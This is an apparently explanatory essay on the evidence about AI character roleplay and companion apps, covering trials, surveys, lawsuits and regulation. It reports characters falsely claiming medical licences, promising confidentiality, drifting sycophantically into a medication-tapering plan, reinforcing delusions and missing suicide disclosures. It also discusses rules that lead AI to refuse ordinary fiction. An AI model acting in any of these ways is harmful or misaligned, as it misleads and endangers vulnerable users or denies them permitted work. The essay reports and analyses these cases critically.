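The trial randomly assigned 254 adults to the app or to surveys alone. Among those who answered a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points with the app and 3.7 without it (d = 0.70). After a month, the drops were 9.8 and 7.3 (d = 0.26). The gap had narrowed because the surveys-only group kept improving, so the session may mainly have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

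That first effect is larger than any in the month-long companion trials, but this trial measured a different outcome and gave the control group no alternative activity. Twenty minutes spent writing about the breakup might have helped too. A third of the participants also didn't respond at one week. The trial shows that a chatbot can be useful without playing anyone, but not whether the man who told his regrets to an AI version of his ex-partner would have been better off with overit.

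### Lonely users, or users made lonely

Surveys often find that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't. This would happen even if companions had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people have more reason to try one.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 adults are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely adults and 10% of the others use an AI companion. There will be 60 lonely users and 80 users who aren't lonely. About 43% of users will be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users, even though the companion has had no effect on anyone's loneliness. If the companion then helps 15 of the 60 stop being lonely, users will still be about twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful.

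In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were also more likely to use it for companionship, so loneliness may have come before the use. The wider gap among those who confided a great deal may also be because people with more troubles have more to confide.

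Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the survey, told Stanford HAI that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". She may be right, but a survey taken once can't show how people felt before they started using AI characters.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They surveyed people four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the only significant link ran the other way, from feeling disconnected to using chatbots more.

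Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Each effect may be real, and together they could form a loop, but another event could also produce the pattern. For example, someone who moves to a new city may start talking to a chatbot in the first month and feel most isolated in the fourth.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of Character.AI users. It surveyed 1,182 people, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

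These associations are small. One standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and that path accounted for a drop in well-being of only about 0.02. The researchers asked about time with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or whether people who had lost touch with friends had kept using chatbots. Most of the original sample was missing by then. The people who came back had been lighter users and less happy at the start, so the heaviest users were under-represented.

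The two surveys of Character.AI users also disagree. In the first, more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, and only companionship was associated with lower well-being. In the second, sustained use was associated with lower well-being whether the researchers measured intensity, companionship or confiding. The positive result in the first survey may partly reflect its measure of intensity, which the team adapted from a scale of how attached people are to Facebook, since cheerful people may rate any hobby more warmly.

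HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study of companion users that found possible signs of both comfort and harm. The study drew partly on social media posts, which show only what people choose to share.

### Romance, fiction and rehearsal

Most of this research measures loneliness or general well-being, which are suitable outcomes for studying companionship. The trials above did not set out to test the romances and adventures popular on Character.AI, although people often cite this research in arguments about all AI characters. None of the trials assigned people to play a fictional character or paired them with a romantic one.

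Loneliness may be the wrong thing to measure when people roleplay fiction with an AI character. Someone who spends an evening playing a smuggler in a fantasy city may want a good story, and might otherwise have read a novel. A fair trial would compare this roleplay with reading or playing a video game, and would measure enjoyment, sleep and time with friends. The studies of Dungeons & Dragons are a poor substitute for such a trial because their participants played with other people.

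Loneliness scores don't measure how romantic roleplay affects users' real relationships. Kieserman and colleagues describe power imbalances that are familiar from romantic fiction, whose readers don't necessarily want a possessive partner. But an AI character, unlike a novel, answers the user, and the roleplay can continue for months. To find out whether this changes what people accept from real partners, researchers would have to ask about their relationships before and after the roleplay. They would also need to separate people who play love scenes from those who consider the chatbot their partner, since only the second group would lose a relationship if the chatbot became unavailable.

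Rehearsal is the use most like therapy, but the trials of companions are least informative about it. Replika users chatted about whatever they liked, and De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a friendly stranger. Neither trial had people rehearse a difficult conversation, such as telling a father that his silence had hurt. Tom could also rehearse that conversation successfully and be just as lonely that night, so a measure of loneliness could miss the benefit.

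A useful trial would recruit people who had put off a difficult conversation. Some would rehearse it with an AI playing the other person, some would plan it with an AI coach that didn't play a role, and some would write down what they wanted to say. A month later, researchers would ask participants whether they had had the conversation and how it went and, where possible, ask the other person what they thought. The coaching group would help test whether talking a problem through provides most of the benefit, as the breakup trial suggests it might. Researchers would seek the other person's view because someone who has practised with a gentle AI could feel well prepared and still handle the real conversation badly.

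Studies of social anxiety would have to measure whether participants meet people, because an anxious man might grow very comfortable talking to an AI and still avoid his colleagues in the office kitchen.

### People and periods the studies leave out

The trials enrolled adults or university students, so they can't show what happens to a 13-year-old who talks to a character every evening. They also mostly tested people who had not sought out a companion; in the trial by Fang and colleagues, 72% had never used one. Giving Replika to people who would never have downloaded it fairly tests the average effect, but the people most drawn to such an app may respond differently.

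Participants also used the AI lightly. Those in Fang's study averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Those in Kirk's study had conversations of five to ten minutes. Someone who spends three hours a night in a story is far outside that range. The trials lasted six weeks at most and the surveys about a year, so none could follow a teenager who grows up with the same character.

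Some groups are too small in these samples to study separately. Non-binary people made up about 5% of the Character.AI users in the year-long study. In the 2025 survey, non-binary people were considerably more likely than women to use chatbots mainly for companionship, perhaps because they had less support elsewhere. Results from English-speaking countries may not hold in China, where studies by Zheng and colleagues and by Li and Lan found people using AI characters to talk to relatives, supervisors and the dead.

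Finally, trials of this size can't reliably detect rare, serious harms. If a character seriously harmed one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among Kirk's 2,028 participants would be about 18%. At the same rate, about 2,000 of Character.AI's 20 million users would be seriously harmed.

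## How AI character play goes wrong

Trials and surveys are too small to pick up rare, serious harms, so most evidence of these harms comes from lawsuits, product tests and reports of individual cases. A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement ends the case before a court decides who was right. The Character.AI lawsuits described here have either settled or are still undecided, so none has established that a character caused a death or an injury. Product testers look for dangerous replies, so the replies they get may differ from what most users see.

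The reports describe four main problems. A character makes a false claim about the real world and the user believes it. A character agrees with a dangerous idea and builds on it. A user finds it hard to stop the roleplay. A user in real danger says so inside a story, and the character answers as if it were part of the plot.

### A psychiatrist with a false licence number

A Pennsylvania state investigator opened a free Character.AI account and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that as a doctor it could judge whether medication might help. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania,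 it said yes and gave an invalid licence number.

Characters on other services have also claimed to be licensed. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a journalist false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (404 Media) describes a character that gave a reporter a licence number and offered to help verify it.

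When a patient in a scene asks a psychiatrist played by an AI about her qualifications, the model is likely to invent a medical school and a licence number, because those are plausible next lines. That answer suits someone writing a hospital drama, but someone thinking of changing their tablets might type the same question and need to know that nobody qualified is there. In psychodrama, a helper playing a doctor could hear that a group member had started asking for real advice, and either the helper or the director could stop the scene.

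Character.AI warns users that its characters are fictional. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report from two American consumer groups, describes a researcher's tests of five of the service's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. A notice at the start said that the character was not a real person or a licensed professional, but it disappeared once the chat began. A line telling users to treat everything as fiction stayed at the bottom of the screen. Yet one character's public description called it a licensed therapist.

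In STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Hengesbach describes what appears to be one of these tests. She writes that she easily remembered it was fiction because she had made up her symptoms. A user with real symptoms wouldn't have that reminder.

All five characters also promised to keep the conversation confidential, although the company's terms let it use and make money from what people type. In late 2026, the company went bankrupt and put its service up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale would include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, and that 42 attorneys general opposed it.

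The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18s' accounts would transfer and that the buyer would keep running the service. This answers part of the objection, but adults' chats will still pass to a new owner if the court approves the sale. Someone who knew that the therapist was an AI could still have believed its promise of secrecy.

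### Agreement that grows over a long chat

The tester in *No license required* played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked both their antidepressant and their psychiatrist. Each character had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages. Two of the five eventually wrote plans for coming off the drug, although both had begun by urging the user to talk to a doctor. One of them, named simply "Therapist", changed its advice like this:

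| Message | What the user wrote | How the character replied |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Maybe I should stop | Asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew |
| 63 | I just want to stop | Praised the user's bravery and honesty |
| 68 | Is this a good idea? | Warned about withdrawal and advised a doctor's guidance |
| 97 | How should I do it? | Gave a schedule for reducing the dose |
| 108 | Is this the right decision? | Said yes, and that they would watch for the risks together |
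| 115 | My psychiatrist said the drug was good for me | Suggested forgetting professional advice for a moment |
| 120 | What should I do? | Said to trust their instincts |

The character repeated the warning at message 68, when the user asked directly, but answered yes to a similar question 40 messages later. The psychiatrist character stayed cautious for longer. At message 92 it still recommended that the user talk to their own psychiatrist, but by message 149 it was offering to discuss how to taper off the drug.

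Part of the explanation is **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and Hengesbach and Winters cite research in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy. They also report that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, users shared replies that promoted delusions or encouraged someone to stop taking medication.

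The length of the chat matters too. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The head of a research team at Anthropic told TechCrunch that as a conversation grows, the earlier messages start to influence the model more than what it learned about how its usual assistant persona behaves. If a therapist character has praised the user's courage three times, more praise fits the conversation better than a sudden warning. This explanation is consistent with the drift away from the assistant persona that Lu and colleagues found. A character app may start further from that persona because it instructs the model to be someone else.

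Long chats would be riskier than short ones even without drift. Suppose a character gives a safe reply 98% of the time, regardless of earlier replies. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Over 100 replies, it is about 87%. Drift makes this worse because an unsafe reply stays in the chat and makes another more likely.

The test can't show how often this happens. Even if the five chats were a random sample, two failures out of five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The researchers also designed the user to be dissatisfied with the medication, and the tester kept bringing up stopping it. Many real patients are dissatisfied too, though, and some would also keep asking.

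A prescriber with the same patient could look up why she had changed the drug, ask about earlier attempts to stop, and arrange a follow-up visit. The character promised to watch for risks but had no way to do so. Earlier users complained that AI characters were too mild to play a convincing bully. When a character plays a therapist, the same eagerness to please can be more dangerous than hostility, because the user has less reason to resist it.

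### When the idea is a delusion

Improvisers keep a scene going by accepting what their partner invents. If Tom tells an AI detective that his father is having him followed, the detective may well say there is a car parked outside. That is good play if Tom is writing a thriller. But if he really believes he is being followed, the car is a new detail that seems to come from someone else, although the model built it from his own message. He may report the car as a fact the next evening, and the story can grow.

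*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Frances and Ramos, Psychiatric Times, 2025) collects cases from academic databases and the news. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe he was living in a simulation, and cut down contact with friends and family on a chatbot's instructions. ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication.

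Hannah Madden, 32, makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. She first used ChatGPT for work, then asked it about philosophy and spirituality. According to Hengesbach and Winters, she alleges that it encouraged delusions, including the idea that she wasn't human, and affirmed her suicidal thoughts during a crisis. Doctors later admitted her to psychiatric care against her will.

Frances and Ramos call their evidence "necessarily anecdotal". Most of the cases come from journalism and lack the medical history a psychiatric case report would give. The catalogue also contains mistakes. For example, it says someone was stress-testing the companion app Replika when he told it he meant to kill the Queen. The BBC report it cites was about a man who actually wanted to kill her, and a British court jailed him in 2023.

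Many of the delusion cases involved ChatGPT in its ordinary role, so this kind of harm doesn't require a character. We don't know whether playing a character makes it more likely. A story might remind people that none of it is real, or it might let them explore a suspicion for weeks without noticing when they began to believe it.

A clinician would interrupt this process by asking what else could explain the car, and might speak to Tom's family or notice that he had stopped sleeping. The people who practised with hostile avatars had a mental health team, and a therapist controlled everything the avatars said. An AI character's replies draw only on what Tom types about his suspicion, and if it has already made him avoid his sister, he may not tell anyone else about it.

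### Reasons to keep talking

An AI character is available whenever the user wants it, and some apps also prompt the user to come back. After the tests, Character.AI sent emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message". Hengesbach and Winters found that the emails contained only a button leading to the chat, where a new message was waiting. The chat showed three moving dots before each reply, as if someone were typing. It showed no dates or times, so a user scrolling back could not see how long the conversation had lasted.

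If Daniel had created a character based on his mother on such a service, he might get an email saying that Irene had sent him a message. He would know his mother hadn't written it, but he might still find it very hard not to look.

Some of these features are harmless or useful in other settings. Ordinary messaging apps show the same dots, and a character that remembers nothing makes a poor partner in a long story. Character.AI sells better memory to subscribers. In a companion, though, better memory also makes leaving harder, because the user would have to start again with a character that has no memory of them.

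It isn't clear how much dependence these choices cause. Hengesbach and Winters documented the emails but did not test whether the emails kept anyone talking. Frances and Ramos expect widespread addiction but concede that it is too early to estimate its extent. They also claim that engagement has been the top priority in all programming of language models, citing a guide to marketing analysis.

The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that design can increase signs of dependency, but it varied the model's manner and did not test emails or missing timestamps. A company could easily test these, for example by turning the emails off for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' hours of use, sleep and how upset they felt when they stopped.

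Therapy has built-in time limits. A session ends at a set time whether or not the patient wants to continue, and Shear's grief therapists start discussing the end of treatment several sessions ahead. A therapist may earn money from an extra session, but she has professional duties and limited hours. A company that depends on subscriptions or advertising has a reason to want users to stay on its app for a fifth hour, when the app's safeguards may be at their weakest.

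### A crisis inside the story

Sewell Setzer III, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI characters, and their families sued. As Hengesbach and Winters summarise the complaints, the families alleged that characters used sexually explicit and abusive language with both children, who withdrew from the people around them. They also alleged that when the children wrote about suicidal thoughts, the characters neither intervened nor directed them to sources of help. In his last message, Setzer asked about coming "home", and the character encouraged him.

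In a love story, coming home means a reunion, so the most likely next line is a warm reply. Someone who knew the boy had been writing about suicide could have understood the message differently. The model might have had access to the earlier messages, but an instruction to stay in character would still have favored continuing the romance. A therapist who heard the same words would stop the roleplay at once, ask the patient directly what they meant, and stay with them while arranging help.

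A separate program that monitors the chat without playing a character could do some of this, but it would have difficulty telling real crises from fiction because people also write about death in ordinary stories. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 dark scenes involve a real crisis. If the program catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will raise 5,085 alerts, of which only 90, or fewer than one in 50, will be real.

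With odds like these, shutting down every flagged scene would annoy thousands of people and might teach them to avoid certain words. A brief question from outside the story would be much less disruptive. A novelist could answer it and carry on, and someone in danger could say so to a system that was no longer in character. The question would do little for someone who denied being in danger, so the system would also need to offer a way to reach a person.

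Characters have sometimes reportedly brought up self-harm or encouraged it. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes chats from 2025 that Kentucky's attorney general included in a lawsuit. In one, a character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and advised them to starve. The filing also cites a user's March 2025 email to the company's help centre, which reported that a character had turned aggressive and told them to kill themselves. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, so some may have come from people testing the characters.

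Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't, possibly because the company had added safety measures since the chats. But one person's attempts can easily miss a rare failure. If a character behaved this way in one chat out of 100, someone who tried ten would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

### Where the court cases stand

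By early December 2026, the main cases against Character.AI had reached different stages. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also describes a multistate investigation that followed a lawsuit over a child's death.

| Case | What the plaintiffs or states say | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five family lawsuits, including those over Setzer and Peralta | Characters harmed children and failed to respond to suicidal thoughts | Settlement reported in January 2026, with terms not immediately public | Hengesbach and Winters |
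| Kentucky | The product put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and encouraged self-harm | Filed in January 2026; unredacted allegations published in October | Horwitz |
| Pennsylvania | Emilie practised medicine without a licence | Filed on 1 May 2026 | Pennsylvania Department of State |
| Investigation by several states | The company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws | Found "potential" violations, which are not a court's finding | Illinois Attorney General |

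Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, also settled the Setzer case. A spokesman told Horwitz that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and bad publicity, so the settlements don't show whether the characters caused the deaths.

Pennsylvania could also win its case without settling the question of harm. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, and its medical licensing law does not require proof that anyone was injured. A ruling in the state's favour would establish that a character can't lawfully pose as a licensed doctor, but it would not show how many people believed a character that did.

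The bankruptcy makes courts less likely to examine the remaining claims in full. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company filed on 12 October 2026 and wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), the chief executive partly blames legal and regulatory pressure. The company still faced state and international investigations and private lawsuits after the auction, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

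### Cases without rates

Critics of these reports point out that any product with enough users will have tragedies among them. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, about 5,000 of Character.AI's 20 million users would do so even if the characters had no effect. If the characters raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 500 more cases, but the news stories would look much the same as they would without them.

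Many people who have a crisis involving a chatbot were already unwell. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend more time online, so heavy chatbot use could be an early sign of the illness. A lonely teenager might confide in a character because nobody listens to them. In a case like that, the character could be a cause of harm, a comfort, or just the place where the teenager wrote about their distress.

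These are good reasons not to calculate a danger rate from the cases, but they don't excuse the replies. A woman who was already ill can still get worse if a chatbot talks her out of her medication, and people like her are among those most likely to want a therapist late at night. We can also tell from a transcript that a reply was dangerous without knowing what it led to, because telling a patient to disregard her doctor is bad advice even if she ignores it.

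The deaths and delusions linked to ChatGPT make it harder to blame characters in particular. Adam Raine, aged 16, began using ChatGPT for homework. His family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT came to support his suicidal plans, though nobody had asked it to play a fictional part. Long, agreeable conversations may therefore be a larger cause of harm than fiction, and a character may add to the risk mainly when it hides who is speaking or keeps the system from stepping out of the role.

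Better evidence would require comparing people who came to harm with similar people who didn't. Researchers could ask patients newly admitted with psychosis, and others of the same age and background, how much they had used AI characters before any symptoms appeared, since later use could be a result of the illness. Chat logs would be more reliable than memory, but researchers would have to ask users for permission to read them, because many users believed a character's promise that nobody else would.

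## What bans on character play prevent and cost

Lawmakers and companies acted before better evidence was available. By December 2026, California and China had rules for AI companions, Character.AI had ended open-ended chats for teenagers, and two of China's largest AI apps had switched off characters that users had spent years building.

A blanket ban forbids character play for everyone, or for a whole class of people, regardless of individual circumstances. None of the laws described here bans it for all adults. Several set an age limit, which is a blanket ban for children only. Others are conditional rules, which allow play if the service meets certain requirements, such as reminding people to take breaks.

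### Age limits

In October 2025, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having "open-ended" chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day, and it planned to let under-18s make videos and stories with characters instead (Fortune, 2025). The company also promised new age checks, but *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that people soon questioned them. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, describes a service that asks for a date of birth but doesn't verify it.

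A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because it might in effect ban children from using conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). His worry was reasonable, since any language model could foreseeably say something harmful.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. A narrower federal bill, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate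 committee has approved four child-safety proposals, while the House has passed a rival package that several senators call "toothless".

State legislatures have been more active, with nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which has a separate column for bills that would ban minors' access. Some of this work may not last, because a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

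### Conditional rules

California's main law on AI companions, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The law exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, so lawmakers evidently saw a difference between fiction and companionship.

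*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed further laws to protect children online in September 2026, including one that limits their chatbot sessions. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect in January 2027. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that these two states' laws also restrict ways of manipulating minors, such as messages in which a character acts as though the user has abandoned it.

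Few of these conditions would have helped in the cases that prompted the laws. Most users already know that the character is an AI, and three hours is a long time for a child in danger to wait for a reminder. The procedure for self-harm matters more, but it depends on the system recognising a real crisis within a roleplay.

### China's rule on simulated relatives

China's final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures* (2026), took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services of this kind.

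For adults, the rules set conditions on the service. It must not flatter users so much that they become dependent on it, and it must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, it must end the conversation promptly and may not prolong it to keep them there.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation draft (2025) went further and would have banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. A 75-year-old widow could not have talked to an AI version of her husband, even if she clearly understood what it was. The final version drops this ban and instead requires guidance and clear risk warnings for older users. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talked of suicide. The final version requires the company to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but does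 not require a human to take over.

China's new rules still allow an adult to talk to a simulated parent, but many adults lost the characters they had. Tencent's Yuanbao removed user-built characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used characters. ByteDance and Alibaba both cited uncertainty about the new rules, according to Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*.

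Their caution is understandable because the rules don't define how much emotional interaction counts as "sustained". The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. For a company whose main product is a general assistant, removing the characters is the safest response. A vague condition can therefore have the same effect as a ban, even though the law permits the activity.

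### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies also publish rules about when a model may play a part. Anthropic's constitution, released in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same whatever part it plays. Roleplay a user sets up doesn't count as lying. But Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should give basic safety information or point to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the company using Claude tells it otherwise.

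The word "sincerely" means the model has to judge whether a user is asking in earnest, which can be difficult. A model playing a suspect can say yes when a detective in the story asks "Are you even human?", but a lonely user might type the same words and want a truthful answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, tells them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18, which steer models away from immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers even when the user presents it as fiction. This puts an age limit on that kind of roleplay, while the rest of OpenAI's approach is conditional.

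These documents describe what the companies want, and a model can drift from its training over a long chat. They still resemble a psychodrama director's work more than most laws do, because they include guidance on when a player should leave the role.

### The case for a ban

The case for a ban is clearest for children. Neither a 13-year-old nor anyone else can judge what a year of nightly romance with an AI character might do to her, because the trials enrolled only adults and university students. Her parents may not know that the character exists. Societies don't usually let companies try out untested products on children.

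The argument for banning character play for adults starts from the difficulty of screening. Even drama therapists and avatar therapists, who meet their patients, have no tested list of people who should not take part. An app may have little more than an email address and a self-reported date of birth. Signs of trouble appear later, inside a story, where they look like fiction. If nobody can tell in advance who will come to harm, a rule meant to protect only vulnerable people will cover those who look vulnerable and may miss others who are at risk.

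Commercial pressure also weakens conditional rules. The company usually decides whether a character flatters too much or a scene has gone on too long, and it may earn more if the user stays. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms have also tried to word state rules so that some of their main products are exempt. A ban is easier to enforce. An inspector using a child's account can find out in five minutes whether an app offers a virtual boyfriend, but she would have to read thousands of private chats to learn whether it breaks character at the right moment.

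Finally, some of the possible harm from character play is permanent. Lawmakers can lift a mistaken ban, and people will have missed some stories in the meantime. But if allowing character play turns out to be a mistake, some of the people it harmed may be dead. Trials are too small to detect rare harms, so many people could die before the harm is proven.

These arguments are strong for children and for characters that form long romantic attachments, but weaker for a ban on all character play. Such a ban could leave some people with nobody to practise with, and a year lost that way is hard to make up. It would also do nothing about harm that involves ordinary assistants. Lawmakers would need to define a character, too. If the polite assistant is a kind of character, as Anthropic's researchers think, they would have to draw the line somewhere else, perhaps at romance, a human backstory or pretending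 to be a real person.

### What users and writers lose

Under a ban, Tom would lose his rehearsals, but nobody has tested whether they help, so we don't know how much that would matter. The comfort of an AI companion is better documented but brief, so a ban might do the average adult user little harm, judging by measured well-being alone.

That leaves out enjoyment, though, and we don't usually ask novels or card games to reduce loneliness before we let adults have them.

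Bans may also deprive teenagers of a way to try out identities. In a survey of 344 Character.AI users, Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, found people projecting parts of their own identity onto characters. She cites research showing that trying out identities online can particularly help young people from marginalised groups who have little support offline. She also found compulsive use and replayed trauma, and an anonymous survey can't show how common these good or bad experiences are. Bhat proposes design changes, such as prompts for users to reflect on what they are doing and more openness about how characters work.

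Bans on character play can lead an AI to refuse writers and actors help with ordinary fiction. Under OpenAI's principles for teenagers, a 16-year-old rehearsing Juliet for a school play could get notes on the balcony scene, but the AI might refuse to play Romeo. An adult novelist may have the same problem if the company's software wrongly classifies him as a teenager. A filter for dark scenes would affect more writers, because nearly all the scenes it flagged would be ordinary fiction.

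Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that blanket bans and age verification failed to protect children on social media and would do no better with chatbots. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gets some of its funding from technology companies, but civil-liberties groups have objections too. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that a federal bill would impose a single approach to parenting. Parental controls also depend on a helpful parent, and some teenagers turn to a character because they can't talk to their parents.

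### Where the users go

A ban on character play protects people only if they stop doing it. After the Chinese shutdowns, some users uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to bring their characters back, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Smaller apps kept running, and Just Security warns that users may move to them.

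ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Maoxiang's mode for minors keeps only four characters, all of which help with schoolwork. But the app's privacy policy says only that it "may" verify age, and children can get round China's identity checks by registering with an adult's phone number or ID number. The system then treats the child as an adult, which leaves her worse off in one respect than a child on an app with no age limit.

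Nobody has published data on how many people moved elsewhere, how many stopped, or which group was at greater risk. People who use a character for fun can easily find another hobby, so those who make the effort to rebuild their character elsewhere may well be the most attached. If so, a ban would have the least effect on the people it was meant to protect.

### When a character disappears

In February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic roleplay from its app. AI partners that users had talked to for months suddenly stopped responding to sexual advances in kind. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. The following month the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

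In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment. Users who felt that their companion had become a different being were more likely to mourn the old version and think less of the new one. In further experiments, users expected to mourn their AI companion more than other products they owned. This mourning is real distress, but the study does not establish how many people became ill or how long they took to recover.

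In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks surveyed people who used the companion app Soulmate around the time it shut down in 2023. Some users hardly minded, while others grieved as they would for a person. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

Reports from China follow the same pattern. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a postgraduate student who had talked to a character called Scaramouche for more than five hours a day. She said he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt, and that the company had in effect ended their relationship. None of the trials involved nearly that much use, so they can't show whether she was better or worse off with him.

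A woman called Chen had built a character from recordings of her former boyfriend's voice so she could say things she had kept to herself. They exchanged over 35,000 messages. She came to see her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past, and began to value the character more than her real memories. Still, she was overcome with grief at the shutdown, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of him on a different service.

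Chen's case is a reason not to let the attachment grow, and also not to cut it off suddenly. Her distress doesn't prove that the character was good for her, just as withdrawal doesn't prove that a drug was. But a regulator who ends a million of these relationships in a day should expect serious distress in some people, and can plan for it.

How a company closes the service probably matters. Doubao's users had about ten days' notice and then three months to read and save their chats, while Qwen's users got no such period, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. A doctoral student who studies AI companionship told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. A company could give three months' notice and let each user choose a last scene, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

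Sudden changes in a character's personality can also hurt users. Yang reports in *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* that some Chinese users mourned partners who had only become colder after an update. A conditional rule that makes characters less affectionate could therefore cause some of the same distress as a ban.

### Paternalism and the dead

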